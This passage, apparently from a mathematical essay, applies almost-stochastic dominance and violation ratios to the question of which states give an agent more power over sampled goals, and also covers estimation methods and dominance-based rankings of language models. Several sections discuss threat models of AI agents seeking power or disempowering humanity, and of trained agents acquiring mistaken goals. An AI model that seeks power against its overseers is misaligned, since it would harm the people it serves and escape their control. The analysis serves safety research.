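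## Choosing the tolerance and the reference distribution

Almost-dominance ranks the workshop above the closet at a tolerance of 1/4 but not at 1/5, so an observer has to decide which tolerance is reasonable. Economists face the same decision with money, and some have studied people's choices to find a reasonable tolerance. For goals, the observer also has to choose a reference distribution.

### Tolerances inferred from people's choices

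If F's violation ratio against G is 0.1, someone who prefers G must value some dollars more than nine times as much as other dollars. The tolerance must be below 0.1 to keep this person in the class.

Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch used this link in 2010 to infer a tolerance from the lottery choices of 400 subjects. Every subject made the same choice between some pairs of lotteries that the standard dominance rules leave unranked. *Do Cryptocurrency Hedge Funds Outperform Stocks and Bonds for Most Investors?* (Chen and Huang, 2022) gives the resulting tolerance for almost-FSD as 5.9%, which lets the value of a dollar vary by a factor of about 16. The size of the payoffs made almost no difference to the results.

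Choosing F doesn't prove that a person belongs to the class, since some people outside it also choose F. Other lotteries might therefore reveal subjects with more extreme tastes, and 5.9% could be too high.

Insurance choices provide far more data. Suppose a driver can pay $20 extra to lower the deductible by $500, and the chance of theft is 1%. Without the lower deductible, the driver is $20 better off with probability 0.99 and $480 worse off with probability 0.01. Weighted by probability, the gain is $19.80 and the loss is $4.80, so going without has a violation ratio of about 0.2. A driver who buys the lower deductible must value some dollars more than four times as much as other dollars.

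Chen and Huang report estimates that Huang and others made in 2020 from more than 0.9 million choices of this kind.

| Policyholders who must agree | Tolerance | Highest slope allowed, as a multiple of the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14% | 713 |
| 99% | 4.05% | 24 |
| 95% | 7.32% | 13 |

The estimates assume risk aversion, but they also apply to almost-FSD because the curves for two deductibles cross only once. The least favourable utility function is then steep below the crossing and flatter above it, so it is concave even without that assumption.

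Leaving out one policyholder in a hundred raises the tolerance almost thirtyfold. These data don't determine a single tolerance, because its value depends on how many people the ranking must satisfy.

Chen and Huang then apply the 4.05% and 7.32% tolerances to hedge funds that invest in cryptocurrencies, and conclude that most risk-averse investors would prefer these funds to the S&P 500 over periods of nine months to five years. But a tolerance found for deductibles may not apply to investments that can multiply someone's wealth or destroy most of it. For a person with logarithmic utility, a $500 loss hardly changes the value of the next dollar, while a tenfold rise in wealth divides it by ten.

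### What could replace a survey

No comparable survey exists for goals. It is also less clear whom to ask, because the weight ratio describes how far an observer's beliefs about the agent depart from the reference distribution, not how much people's tastes vary.

One possibility is to question the observer, and use the formula for how far a weight ratio can raise a group of goals' probability in reverse. If the observer raises it from p to q, the weight ratio is at least

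[q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)].

With independent uniform rewards, the closet is the best of the three rooms with probability 1/3. An observer who puts this probability at 1/2 has a weight ratio of at least 2. This bound is within the limit of 3 for ranking the workshop above the closet. But if the same observer gives a 1% probability to the closet's reward being above 0.9 and both of the others being below 0.1, the weight ratio is at least 10, because the reference probability is 0.001. A broad question, such as whether the closet is best, gives only a lower bound on the weight ratio, so the answer can't confirm that the ranking's guarantee applies, though it can rule it out.

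The same formula works with frequencies. Someone could train a thousand robots that differ only in their random starting settings and record which room each one prefers. If more than 60% prefer the closet, the weight ratio is above 3. A lower share wouldn't prove that the ratio is below 3, even without sampling error. Almost-dominance also depends on how strongly a robot prefers one room to another, which is hard to tell from its choices.

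Experiments on trained agents give some idea of which goals training produces. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible in an environment with many of them, and then deforested new environments. Both goals are mistaken but close to what the training rewarded. A distribution that treats all outcomes alike gives such goals no extra probability, so this evidence seems more useful for choosing a new reference distribution than for adjusting the tolerance around that one.

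Thorstad expects language models to make fewer mistakes of this kind. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o answered no and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about a system's goals, since its answer about an imaginary case may not match what it does during a long task, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### How much the reference distribution matters

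Independent uniform rewards are a common starting point. Turner and colleagues point out that this distribution has maximum entropy, which roughly means that it adds the least information to the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. However, the distribution depends on the scale used to measure rewards. Drawing the cube root of each reward uniformly is just as simple, but makes high rewards rarer.

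Switching from uniform to cubed rewards affects some rankings much more than others. The workshop ranks above the closet for weight ratios up to 3 with uniform rewards and up to 2.5 with cubed rewards. In the comparison between excluding one of three outcomes and boosting one, the limit drops from 4 to 1, so the ranking no longer tolerates any difference in weights.

Tarsney explains why the shape of the distribution matters in cases like the second. An agent that finds all but a few outcomes about equally good wants control over those few. An agent that sorts outcomes into good and bad, with little difference within each group, mainly wants to end up in the good group.

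Small disagreements about the reference distribution matter less, because the tolerance can allow for them. Suppose a ranking holds for weight ratios up to λ, and a second observer's reference distribution differs from the first by a weight ratio of a. Any reweighting of the second distribution by a ratio of b is a reweighting of the first by at most ab, so the ranking holds for the second observer at ratios up to λ/a. For example, a choice of ten rooms ranks above the closet up to a ratio of 55, so for an observer whose reference distribution differs by a ratio of 5, the ranking holds up to a ratio of at least 11.

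*Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (2015) uses a similar combination for money. It includes every utility function within a certain distance of a reference utility function. For an investor called Hannah, it sets the distance at 0.045, based on which lottery tickets on a list she would be willing to buy. This number limits the root-mean-square difference between two utility functions, and raising it admits more functions, whereas raising ε admits fewer, so it isn't comparable with the tolerances above. But the method shows how one person's choices can set the limit without surveying a whole population.

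### What "most" means

Leshno and Levy use "most" decision makers to mean everyone whose utility function is not too extreme, rather than a numerical majority. Almost-dominance for goals also leaves out extreme weightings.

A majority by count instead requires one state to be better for more than half of the goals, however small the differences are. Turner and colleagues compare this to using a median where POWER uses a mean.

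Turner and colleagues use "most" in another sense, to mean that one state has more POWER than another under a majority of the permuted versions of one distribution of goals. They add that some versions may be likelier than others in practice, so a result that holds for most versions isn't necessarily probable. Each result also compares only two states. Most versions may give shutdown less POWER than the left room, and most may give the left room less than the right one, but these need not be the same versions.

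These meanings can give different results, as they do for exclusion and boosting. Under the uniform distribution, exclusion ranks above boosting both by almost-dominance and by a count of goals. But the vote between permutations doesn't rank the two options, because permuting a goal never changes which option is better for it. Boosting is better for every permutation of a hard-to-please goal, and exclusion is better for every permutation of an easy-to-please one.

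Majorities by count can still produce a cycle when the distribution of goals is symmetric. Suppose each of three states leads to a fixed lottery, and each of three equally likely goals values only one outcome. A state's value for a goal is then the probability that the state's lottery yields that goal's outcome, given here in sixths.

| | Wants outcome 1 | Wants outcome 2 | Wants outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
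| State A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| State B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| State C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B is better than A for two goals out of three, C is better than B for two, and A is better than C for two. If three people, each with one of these goals, share a robot and vote on where to put it, they will move it from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If each move lowers the value for every person by 0.01, all three end up 0.03 worse off than if they had left the robot at A.

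A larger majority doesn't prevent this. With a hundred outcomes arranged in the same way, 99 people out of 100 support each move, and after a hundred moves the robot is back where it started.

### When the rare goal is the real one

Leshno and Levy defend excluding extreme utility functions by saying that these probably don't describe any investor. This defence is much weaker for goals, because a goal that almost-dominance discounts may be the one the agent has. For example, wanting only to stay in the closet is a rare goal for a robot under the uniform distribution, but someone may have built the robot to do exactly that.

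We can partly meet this objection by reporting the violation ratio instead of only a yes or no. Baíllo and colleagues consider this ratio important to determine for lotteries. A reader who sees that a ranking holds for weight ratios up to 55 can decide whether that range includes what they believe about the agent.

However, the weight ratio is no help to a reader who suspects one particular goal, since it is infinite for any positive probability on a single goal if the reference distribution is continuous. For this reader, a different number is more useful. Let D again be the lead in POWER, and L the largest loss that the higher state brings under any goal. If a share θ of the probability moves to the worst goal, the lead becomes (1 − θ)D − θL. The ranking therefore holds as long as

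θ ≤ D/(D + L).

| Higher state | Lower state | Highest weight ratio | Largest share on the worst goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 2 rooms | Closet | 3 | 14% |
| Choice of 10 rooms | Closet | 55 | 29% |
| Choice of 100 rooms | Closet | 5,050 | 33% |
| 99 certain outcomes and a 99% chance of one more | That one outcome for certain | At least 4,900 | 98% |

The last two rows have similar weight ratios but very different shares. A robot that wants only the closet loses everything if it gets a hundred other rooms instead, so L is 1. An agent with the hundred outcomes loses at most 0.01, because it can almost always get what it wants. The objection from rare goals is therefore serious for the first three rankings and much less so for the last. If we are certain that the agent has the worst goal, the last ranking is wrong too, but the loss from acting on it is very small.

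### Small errors about many outcomes

A weight ratio of 55 seems generous, but it applies to whole goals, and each goal assigns a reward to every room. Suppose the rewards are independent, but the observer thinks that each room's reward may be up to r times as likely to be near some values as near others. With a closet and k other rooms, the weight of a goal is a product of k + 1 factors, so the joint weight ratio can reach r^(k+1). The ranking is guaranteed up to k(k + 1)/2, which allows an r of

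[k(k + 1)/2]^(1/(k+1)).

This is about 1.44 for ten rooms and 1.09 for a hundred. The guarantee seems to protect against hardly any error when the difference in power is greatest.

This bound is very conservative. Two goals reach the full joint ratio only if one has all its rewards at their most favoured values and the other has all of them at their least favoured. The theorem also allows for a weighting that raises the weight of every goal for which the closet is best, whatever its individual rewards. Independent errors about separate rooms can't produce that weighting.

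We can get a better bound by treating the rooms separately. The closet's average reward is highest when values above that average are r times as likely as values below it. If the average is v, this means r(1 − v)² = v², so v is √r/(1 + √r). For each of the other rooms, the density is never below 1/r, so the reward exceeds v with probability at least (1 − v)/r. The best of the k rooms therefore has an average of at least

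1 − ∫ [1 − (1 − v)/r]^k dv ≥ 1 − r/(k + 1),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Comparing the two averages shows that the choice of k rooms has at least as much POWER as the closet whenever

r(1 + √r) ≤ k + 1.

| Rooms to choose from | r allowed by the joint weight ratio | r allowed by the separate calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 18.8 |

So when the errors are independent, more rooms make the ranking safer. The objection still applies when the errors are linked, for example if the training process might have lowered the rewards of all the other rooms together. The observer can then rely only on the joint weight ratio, unless there is reason to treat the rooms as interchangeable.

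### From useful states to what agents do

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that certain things, such as money, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Writers on power often conflate the two. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too.

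A ranking of states by attainable value supports only the first claim. It leaves out whatever the agent did to reach a state. A violation ratio also doesn't measure how much better the higher-ranked state is, so it can't show how much harm or risk an agent would accept to reach it. Thorstad thinks arguments about AI systems disempowering humanity need a claim about how much an agent would accept.

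Thorstad argues that permuted goals are a poor guide to a real agent's behaviour. He imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Most permutations of these values favour a crime. But the person's preference for helping isn't luck, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make a crime more likely.

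Under a symmetric distribution, helping has a probability of 1/4 of being the best of the four outcomes. To be 99.9% sure that the person values helping most, an observer needs a weight ratio of at least 2,997. If the list has 99 crimes, the required ratio is almost 99,000, although the person hasn't changed. A tolerance of a few per cent, like those used for money, would exclude the most sensible view of an ordinary person. This is a good reason not to start from a symmetric distribution when we know how someone acquired their values.

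How far this applies to artificial agents depends on how well training shapes their goals. Thorstad argues that training could be far from perfect and still lead a superintelligent system to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful ways of seeking power. The theorems about permutations and weightings can't settle this disagreement because they don't describe how an agent acquires its goal.

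Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. They might predictably include values that make the systems avoid power or use it harmlessly. An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power, and if that dislike can be arbitrarily strong, no ranking can make its choice certain. Tarsney replies that an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect such a dislike than an attraction to power, so power could still be the more likely choice.

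Tarsney doesn't estimate how much likelier the agent is to choose the stronger position, except where that choice is certain. Such an estimate would require a well-motivated distribution of goals and assumptions about what the agent would lose by seeking power and how likely it would be to succeed. The weight ratios calculated here have the same limitation, since each one starts from a reference distribution that someone has to justify. For some decisions, though, a rough answer is enough. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so someone deciding whether to take precautions may not need to know which choice is more likely.

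## Estimating dominance from sampled goals

The violation ratios so far come from integrals that are easy only because the robot has four places to be. In a larger environment, an observer has to estimate the average gain P and the average loss N from a sample of goals. To compare states s and t:

1. Draw m goals from the reference distribution. Each goal gives every state a reward.
2. Solve for the optimal values of s and t under each goal.
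3. Convert them to attainable values and subtract t's from s's. This gives the difference Δ for that goal.
4. Average the gains and the losses over all m goals to get P and N, and divide N by N + P to get the violation ratio.
5. Draw m of the recorded differences at random, with replacement, and recompute the ratio. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is a bootstrap interval, which shows how much the estimate might vary from one sample to another.

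Value iteration is a standard method for step 2. It starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with its reward plus γ times the best expected value at the next step. Cutting the largest error to a thousandth of its original size takes 66 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 688 when γ is 0.99. Each solution gives a value for every state, so comparing more pairs of states requires no further solving.

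We must evaluate both states on the same sampled goals. If we drew a separate sample for each state, we couldn't tell which goals favour which state. We could still estimate the difference in POWER, but we would need more goals to estimate it as precisely. When γ is close to 1, for example, estimating the hall's lead over the workshop would take about 3.5 times as many goals.

### A run with eight goals

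Suppose we compare the workshop with the closet and draw these eight goals:

| Goal | Closet | Workshop | Garden | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

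The gains add up to 2.17 and the losses to 0.33, so P is about 0.27 and N about 0.04. The estimated violation ratio is 0.33/2.50, or 0.13, about half the true value of 0.25.

The bootstrap interval runs from 0 to about 0.4. It reaches 0 because a tenth of the resamples leave out both goals that favour the closet. Even so, goal 3 alone rules out dominance by the workshop.

A larger sample narrows the interval. For this pair, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.49/√m, so a thousand goals would usually give an estimate within 0.03 of the true ratio, and ten thousand within 0.01.

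The ordinary bootstrap is less reliable for lotteries because the difference between the two curves is itself an estimate, and the violation area counts only the part with one sign. The calculation therefore changes abruptly where the curves meet, so Song and Sun use a modified bootstrap designed for such cases. For goals, we know each Δ exactly if we can solve the decision process exactly. N and P are then plain averages, and the ordinary bootstrap works as long as the sample contains enough goals of both kinds.

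### What a sample cannot show

Goals that favour t may exist even if none of the m sampled goals does. If such goals together have probability p, the sample contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. So if none of a thousand sampled goals favours t, we can conclude with 95% confidence that goals favouring t have a probability of at most about 0.3%.

For the agent with a hundred outcomes, one goal in a hundred favours the narrower position, so a sample of a hundred goals has a 37% chance of containing no such goal. In that case, every resample would give a violation ratio of 0, and the bootstrap interval would contain only 0 even though the true ratio is above 0.

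The same sample can still support almost-dominance. If attainable values lie between 0 and 1, no loss is larger than 1, so N can't exceed the probability of the contrary goals. If none of a thousand sampled goals is contrary, N is at most about 0.003. If P is 0.25, the violation ratio is then at most about 0.012.

Baíllo and colleagues describe the same limit for lotteries. When one lottery dominates another, an arbitrarily small change can generally produce a pair in which neither dominates, and no sample can distinguish the two cases. Statisticians can therefore reject dominance but cannot establish it. Almost-dominance allows a more useful test, in which the null hypothesis is that the violation ratio is above the tolerance, so rejecting it is evidence for almost-dominance.

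The ratio is also unreliable when two states are nearly tied. The workshop and the garden have the same attainable value under every goal, so N and P are both 0 and the ratio is undefined. If small numerical errors make the computed values differ, the ratio could be anything between 0 and 1. Baíllo and colleagues avoid this by reporting two numbers, which for states would be the lead P − N and the total difference N + P. When both are close to zero, the states are nearly tied, whatever the ratio is.

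Errors in the solutions can also create losses that don't exist. The hall dominates the closet, but the two tie under about a third of goals. If each Δ has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, about half of these ties will look like losses, and the estimated violation ratio will be about 0.6% instead of 0. Sampling more goals won't remove this bias, but solving them more accurately will.

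### Checking every goal exactly

For small decision processes, we can check dominance without sampling. Each policy that never randomises gives one lottery over states. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) defines a closely related quantity, the occupancy measure, as the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. The lotteries here count only states, starting from the next step.

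Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the lotteries available from s, and let y be one of those available from t. We then look for the goal u that most favours y:

maximise u·y − v, subject to u·xᵢ ≤ v for every i,

with every reward between 0 and 1. The number v stands for the best value available from s. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. If the maximum is 0, then s is at least as good as y under every goal. If it is positive, the program has found a contrary goal. We repeat this for each of t's lotteries, and s dominates t if every maximum is 0.

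For the hall against the workshop, the largest maximum is 0.1, for a goal that rewards only the garden. This is also the largest loss L, which we can use to calculate what share of the probability could move to the worst goal before the hall lost its lead. The hall leads by about 0.071 in POWER, so that share is 0.071/(0.071 + 0.1), or about 42%.

The number of policies limits this method. With four actions in each of ten states, there are about a million policies, and with twenty states there are about a trillion. We can avoid listing the policies for s because occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative weights that satisfy one balance equation per state. But we still need a separate program for each corner of t's set of lotteries, and there can be as many corners as policies.

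In larger processes, we can search for a contrary goal instead. We start from any sampled goal, find the best lottery from each state, then raise the rewards of outcomes that are more likely under t's lottery and lower the others. Suppose the closet, workshop and garden have rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The hall's best lottery is (0, 0.1, 0.9) and the workshop's is (0, 0, 1), so we raise the garden's reward and lower the workshop's. Repeating this leads to the 0.1 loss that the linear program found. Finding a contrary goal disproves dominance, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because the search may have stopped too early.

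### Ranking language models

Machine-learning researchers have used violation ratios to compare language models. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 models, all now old, on 5,000 instructions. Eight automatic metrics scored each answer, and a weighted geometric mean of the answer's percentiles on those metrics gave a single score. The paper then tested the models' score distributions for first- and second-order dominance, with tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4.

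The choice of tolerance hardly affected the final ranking. At second order, it only changed which models came seventh and eighth. At first order, it also changed the order of the last three. But this doesn't show that the same pairs passed at each tolerance. The final ranking counts how many comparisons each model won, so it gives every model a place even when many pairs are unranked.

The ranking depended more on whether the method considered the size of the differences. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts wins, but last by second-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues attribute this to its many very poor answers, which a count of wins ignores. Comparing states by counting the goals for which each is better has the same problem, because it ignores how much better each state is.

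Nitsure and colleagues square the differences between the distributions, so their tolerances aren't directly comparable with those used here. Their synthetic example compares a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2 to one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The violation ratio is about 0.17 with squaring and 0.22 without it. Squaring can also make the ranking intransitive at a fixed tolerance.

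They also rank each model by its average violation ratio against all the others, to avoid choosing a tolerance. If we rank states this way, the order of two states can depend on a third, even without squaring. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and A is worth 1 and 0.1 under them, B is worth 0.5 under both, and C is worth 0.4 under both. A's violation ratio against B is 0.44 and B's against A is 0.56, so A ranks higher when we compare only those two. When we include C, A's average ratio is 0.39 and B's is 0.28, so B ranks higher.

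A second experiment measured how toxic five models' outputs were on about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts. When the score covered both the prompt and the model's continuation, Falcon 40b came last on each set by second-order dominance, but second on the two sets combined. If the scale were fixed and the sets equally large, a model with the worst average on each set would also have the worst average on both combined. Here, the percentiles depend on which answers are compared, so combining the sets changes the scale, which may explain the result. An observer comparing states should fix the scale of each goal before sampling.

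### Many pairs and related goals

Testing many pairs makes chance findings more likely. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about three would pass by chance if every true violation ratio were exactly at the tolerance. Nitsure and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of pairs. A hundred states make 4,950 pairs, so each test would need a level of about 0.001%. A thousand resamples are too few to measure probabilities that small directly. Nitsure and colleagues use their 1,000 resamples only to estimate the variance, and take the cut-off from a normal distribution.

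*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 exam questions in 14 subjects. It finds that claims about which of two models ranks higher hold up only when the analysis both matches the models' answers question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons. The analysis also allows for questions in the same subject being related.

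Sampled goals correspond to the questions, and states to the models. Goals can be related too. If we draw 100 goals and include all six ways to assign each goal's rewards to three rooms, we get 600 differences but only 100 independent draws. The bootstrap should resample whole groups of six, because resampling differences one at a time could make the interval much too narrow or too wide.

### Several outcomes at once

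Combining several metrics into one score hides how they vary together. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) keep the metrics separate and test almost-dominance on all of them jointly. They use optimal transport, which finds the way to pair outcomes from two distributions with the lowest total penalty, and apply the test to language models.

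Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, develops two relaxations for outcomes with several attributes. The first, compensated dominance, pairs the outcomes of two options to make the expected losses across attributes as small as possible. One option then dominates if these losses are at most a fraction κ of the expected gains. Solving a single transport problem gives the smallest κ for which this holds. (Light writes γ for κ, but γ is the discount rate here.) Müller and Wiesel independently reached an equivalent condition when each attribute counts separately.

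Light's test case compares two groups of sellers on a Brazilian online marketplace, one of which had much better delivery records before 2018. The comparison uses 6,128 orders from the stronger group and 5,545 from the weaker group, all from early 2018. Each order has eight outcomes, such as delivery speed and review score. The stronger group doesn't dominate, because its orders are about half a percentage point more likely to fall below one level of carrier speed. But a κ of 0.036% is enough for it to dominate when the eight outcomes count separately.

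To apply this to states, we can treat each goal as an attribute and the attainable value under it as that attribute's level. A state then has one certain list of values, so there is nothing to pair. If we weight the goals by their probabilities, Light's condition becomes

N ≤ κP, with κ = ε/(1 − ε),

which is almost-dominance at tolerance ε. The transport calculation drops out because the goals are already matched.

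Light's description of who agrees with the ranking does carry over, and it extends the result about weightings to cases where the weight on a goal depends on how well the state serves that goal and others. At a tolerance of 1/4, the workshop ranks above the closet even for an observer who gives extra attainable value up to three times as much weight when a goal is badly served as when it is well served.

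The second relaxation, reference-weighted dominance, is closer to the reweighting of goals. It compares two options on many tests, such as the probability of falling below each of several levels, and limits how much weight any test can receive. Finding the least favourable weighting only requires sorting the results and giving the worst ones as much weight as the limit allows. In the marketplace data, the stronger sellers do worse on only one of 23 distinct tests, and they keep their overall lead until that test receives more than 98% of the weight.

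For states, each sampled goal is a test. Suppose each of the eight goals in the earlier table can have between half and twice its original weight of 1/8. The least favourable weighting gives goals 3 and 6 a weight of 1/4 each, goal 1 a weight of 3/16, and the others 1/16 each. The workshop's average lead then falls from 0.23 to about 0.09. If we required only that no weight be more than four times another, the lead could fall to 0.06, because some goals could then have more than twice their original weight.

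Light's guarantees for finite samples don't carry over directly. They assume that the tests are fixed and the outcomes are sampled, whereas here we sample the tests. A standard bound on averages, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a simple replacement. If attainable values lie between 0 and 1, almost-dominance holds at a tolerance ε chosen in advance, with 95% confidence, when the sample satisfies

ε(N + P) − N ≥ √(1.5/m).

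If a sample's averages match the true ones, a thousand goals are enough to rank the workshop above the closet at a tolerance of about 0.37, and ten thousand are enough at about 0.29. The guarantee is conservative, since the true ratio is 0.25. Unlike the bootstrap, though, it remains valid when the sample contains no contrary goals.

A different approach measures how far an option is from dominating. *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport* (Dentcheva and Yi, 2025) calculates the distance from a lottery to the nearest one that dominates a chosen benchmark by SSD, and uses it as a penalty when no available choice meets the benchmark. For goal-by-goal dominance, the corresponding distance is N, the smallest average increase in s's attainable values that would make s at least as good as t under every goal. Unlike the violation ratio, N shows whether the losses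 are large.

### Choosing policies by dominance

Other researchers use dominance to choose an agent's policy. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) applies FSD to policies when the user's utility function is unknown. The training method in *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, 2026) repeatedly finds the utility function least favourable to a new policy and improves the policy for that function. It accepts the new policy only if its estimated lead over the old one is large enough under that function.

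In *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues (2026) extend dominance to policies with several objectives. They compare the whole joint distribution of results and measure the largest violation. Under some assumptions, their algorithm reaches a policy that no other policy in the same class can improve on by more than ε. This ε is an amount of improvement, so it isn't comparable with a tolerance, which is a share.

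*Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) uses examples of behaviour instead of a known set of objectives. It trains an agent to match or beat the examples across a range of reward functions, and pairs the agent's behaviour with the examples by optimal transport. The later experiment by Farajzadeh and colleagues, with two users of a simulated robot, also measured what share of 100 new paths could each be paired with a different old path that the user liked less. With separate dominance for each user, the share was 100% for the first user and 98.8% for the second. With pairwise comparisons, it was 100% and 41%.

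These methods compare fixed policies, whereas attainable value allows a different policy for each goal. A method that looks for one policy to suit every goal would therefore miss the power that comes from having several to choose from. Searching for the least favourable utility function is more useful here, because the same idea can find contrary goals when a process has too many policies to list.
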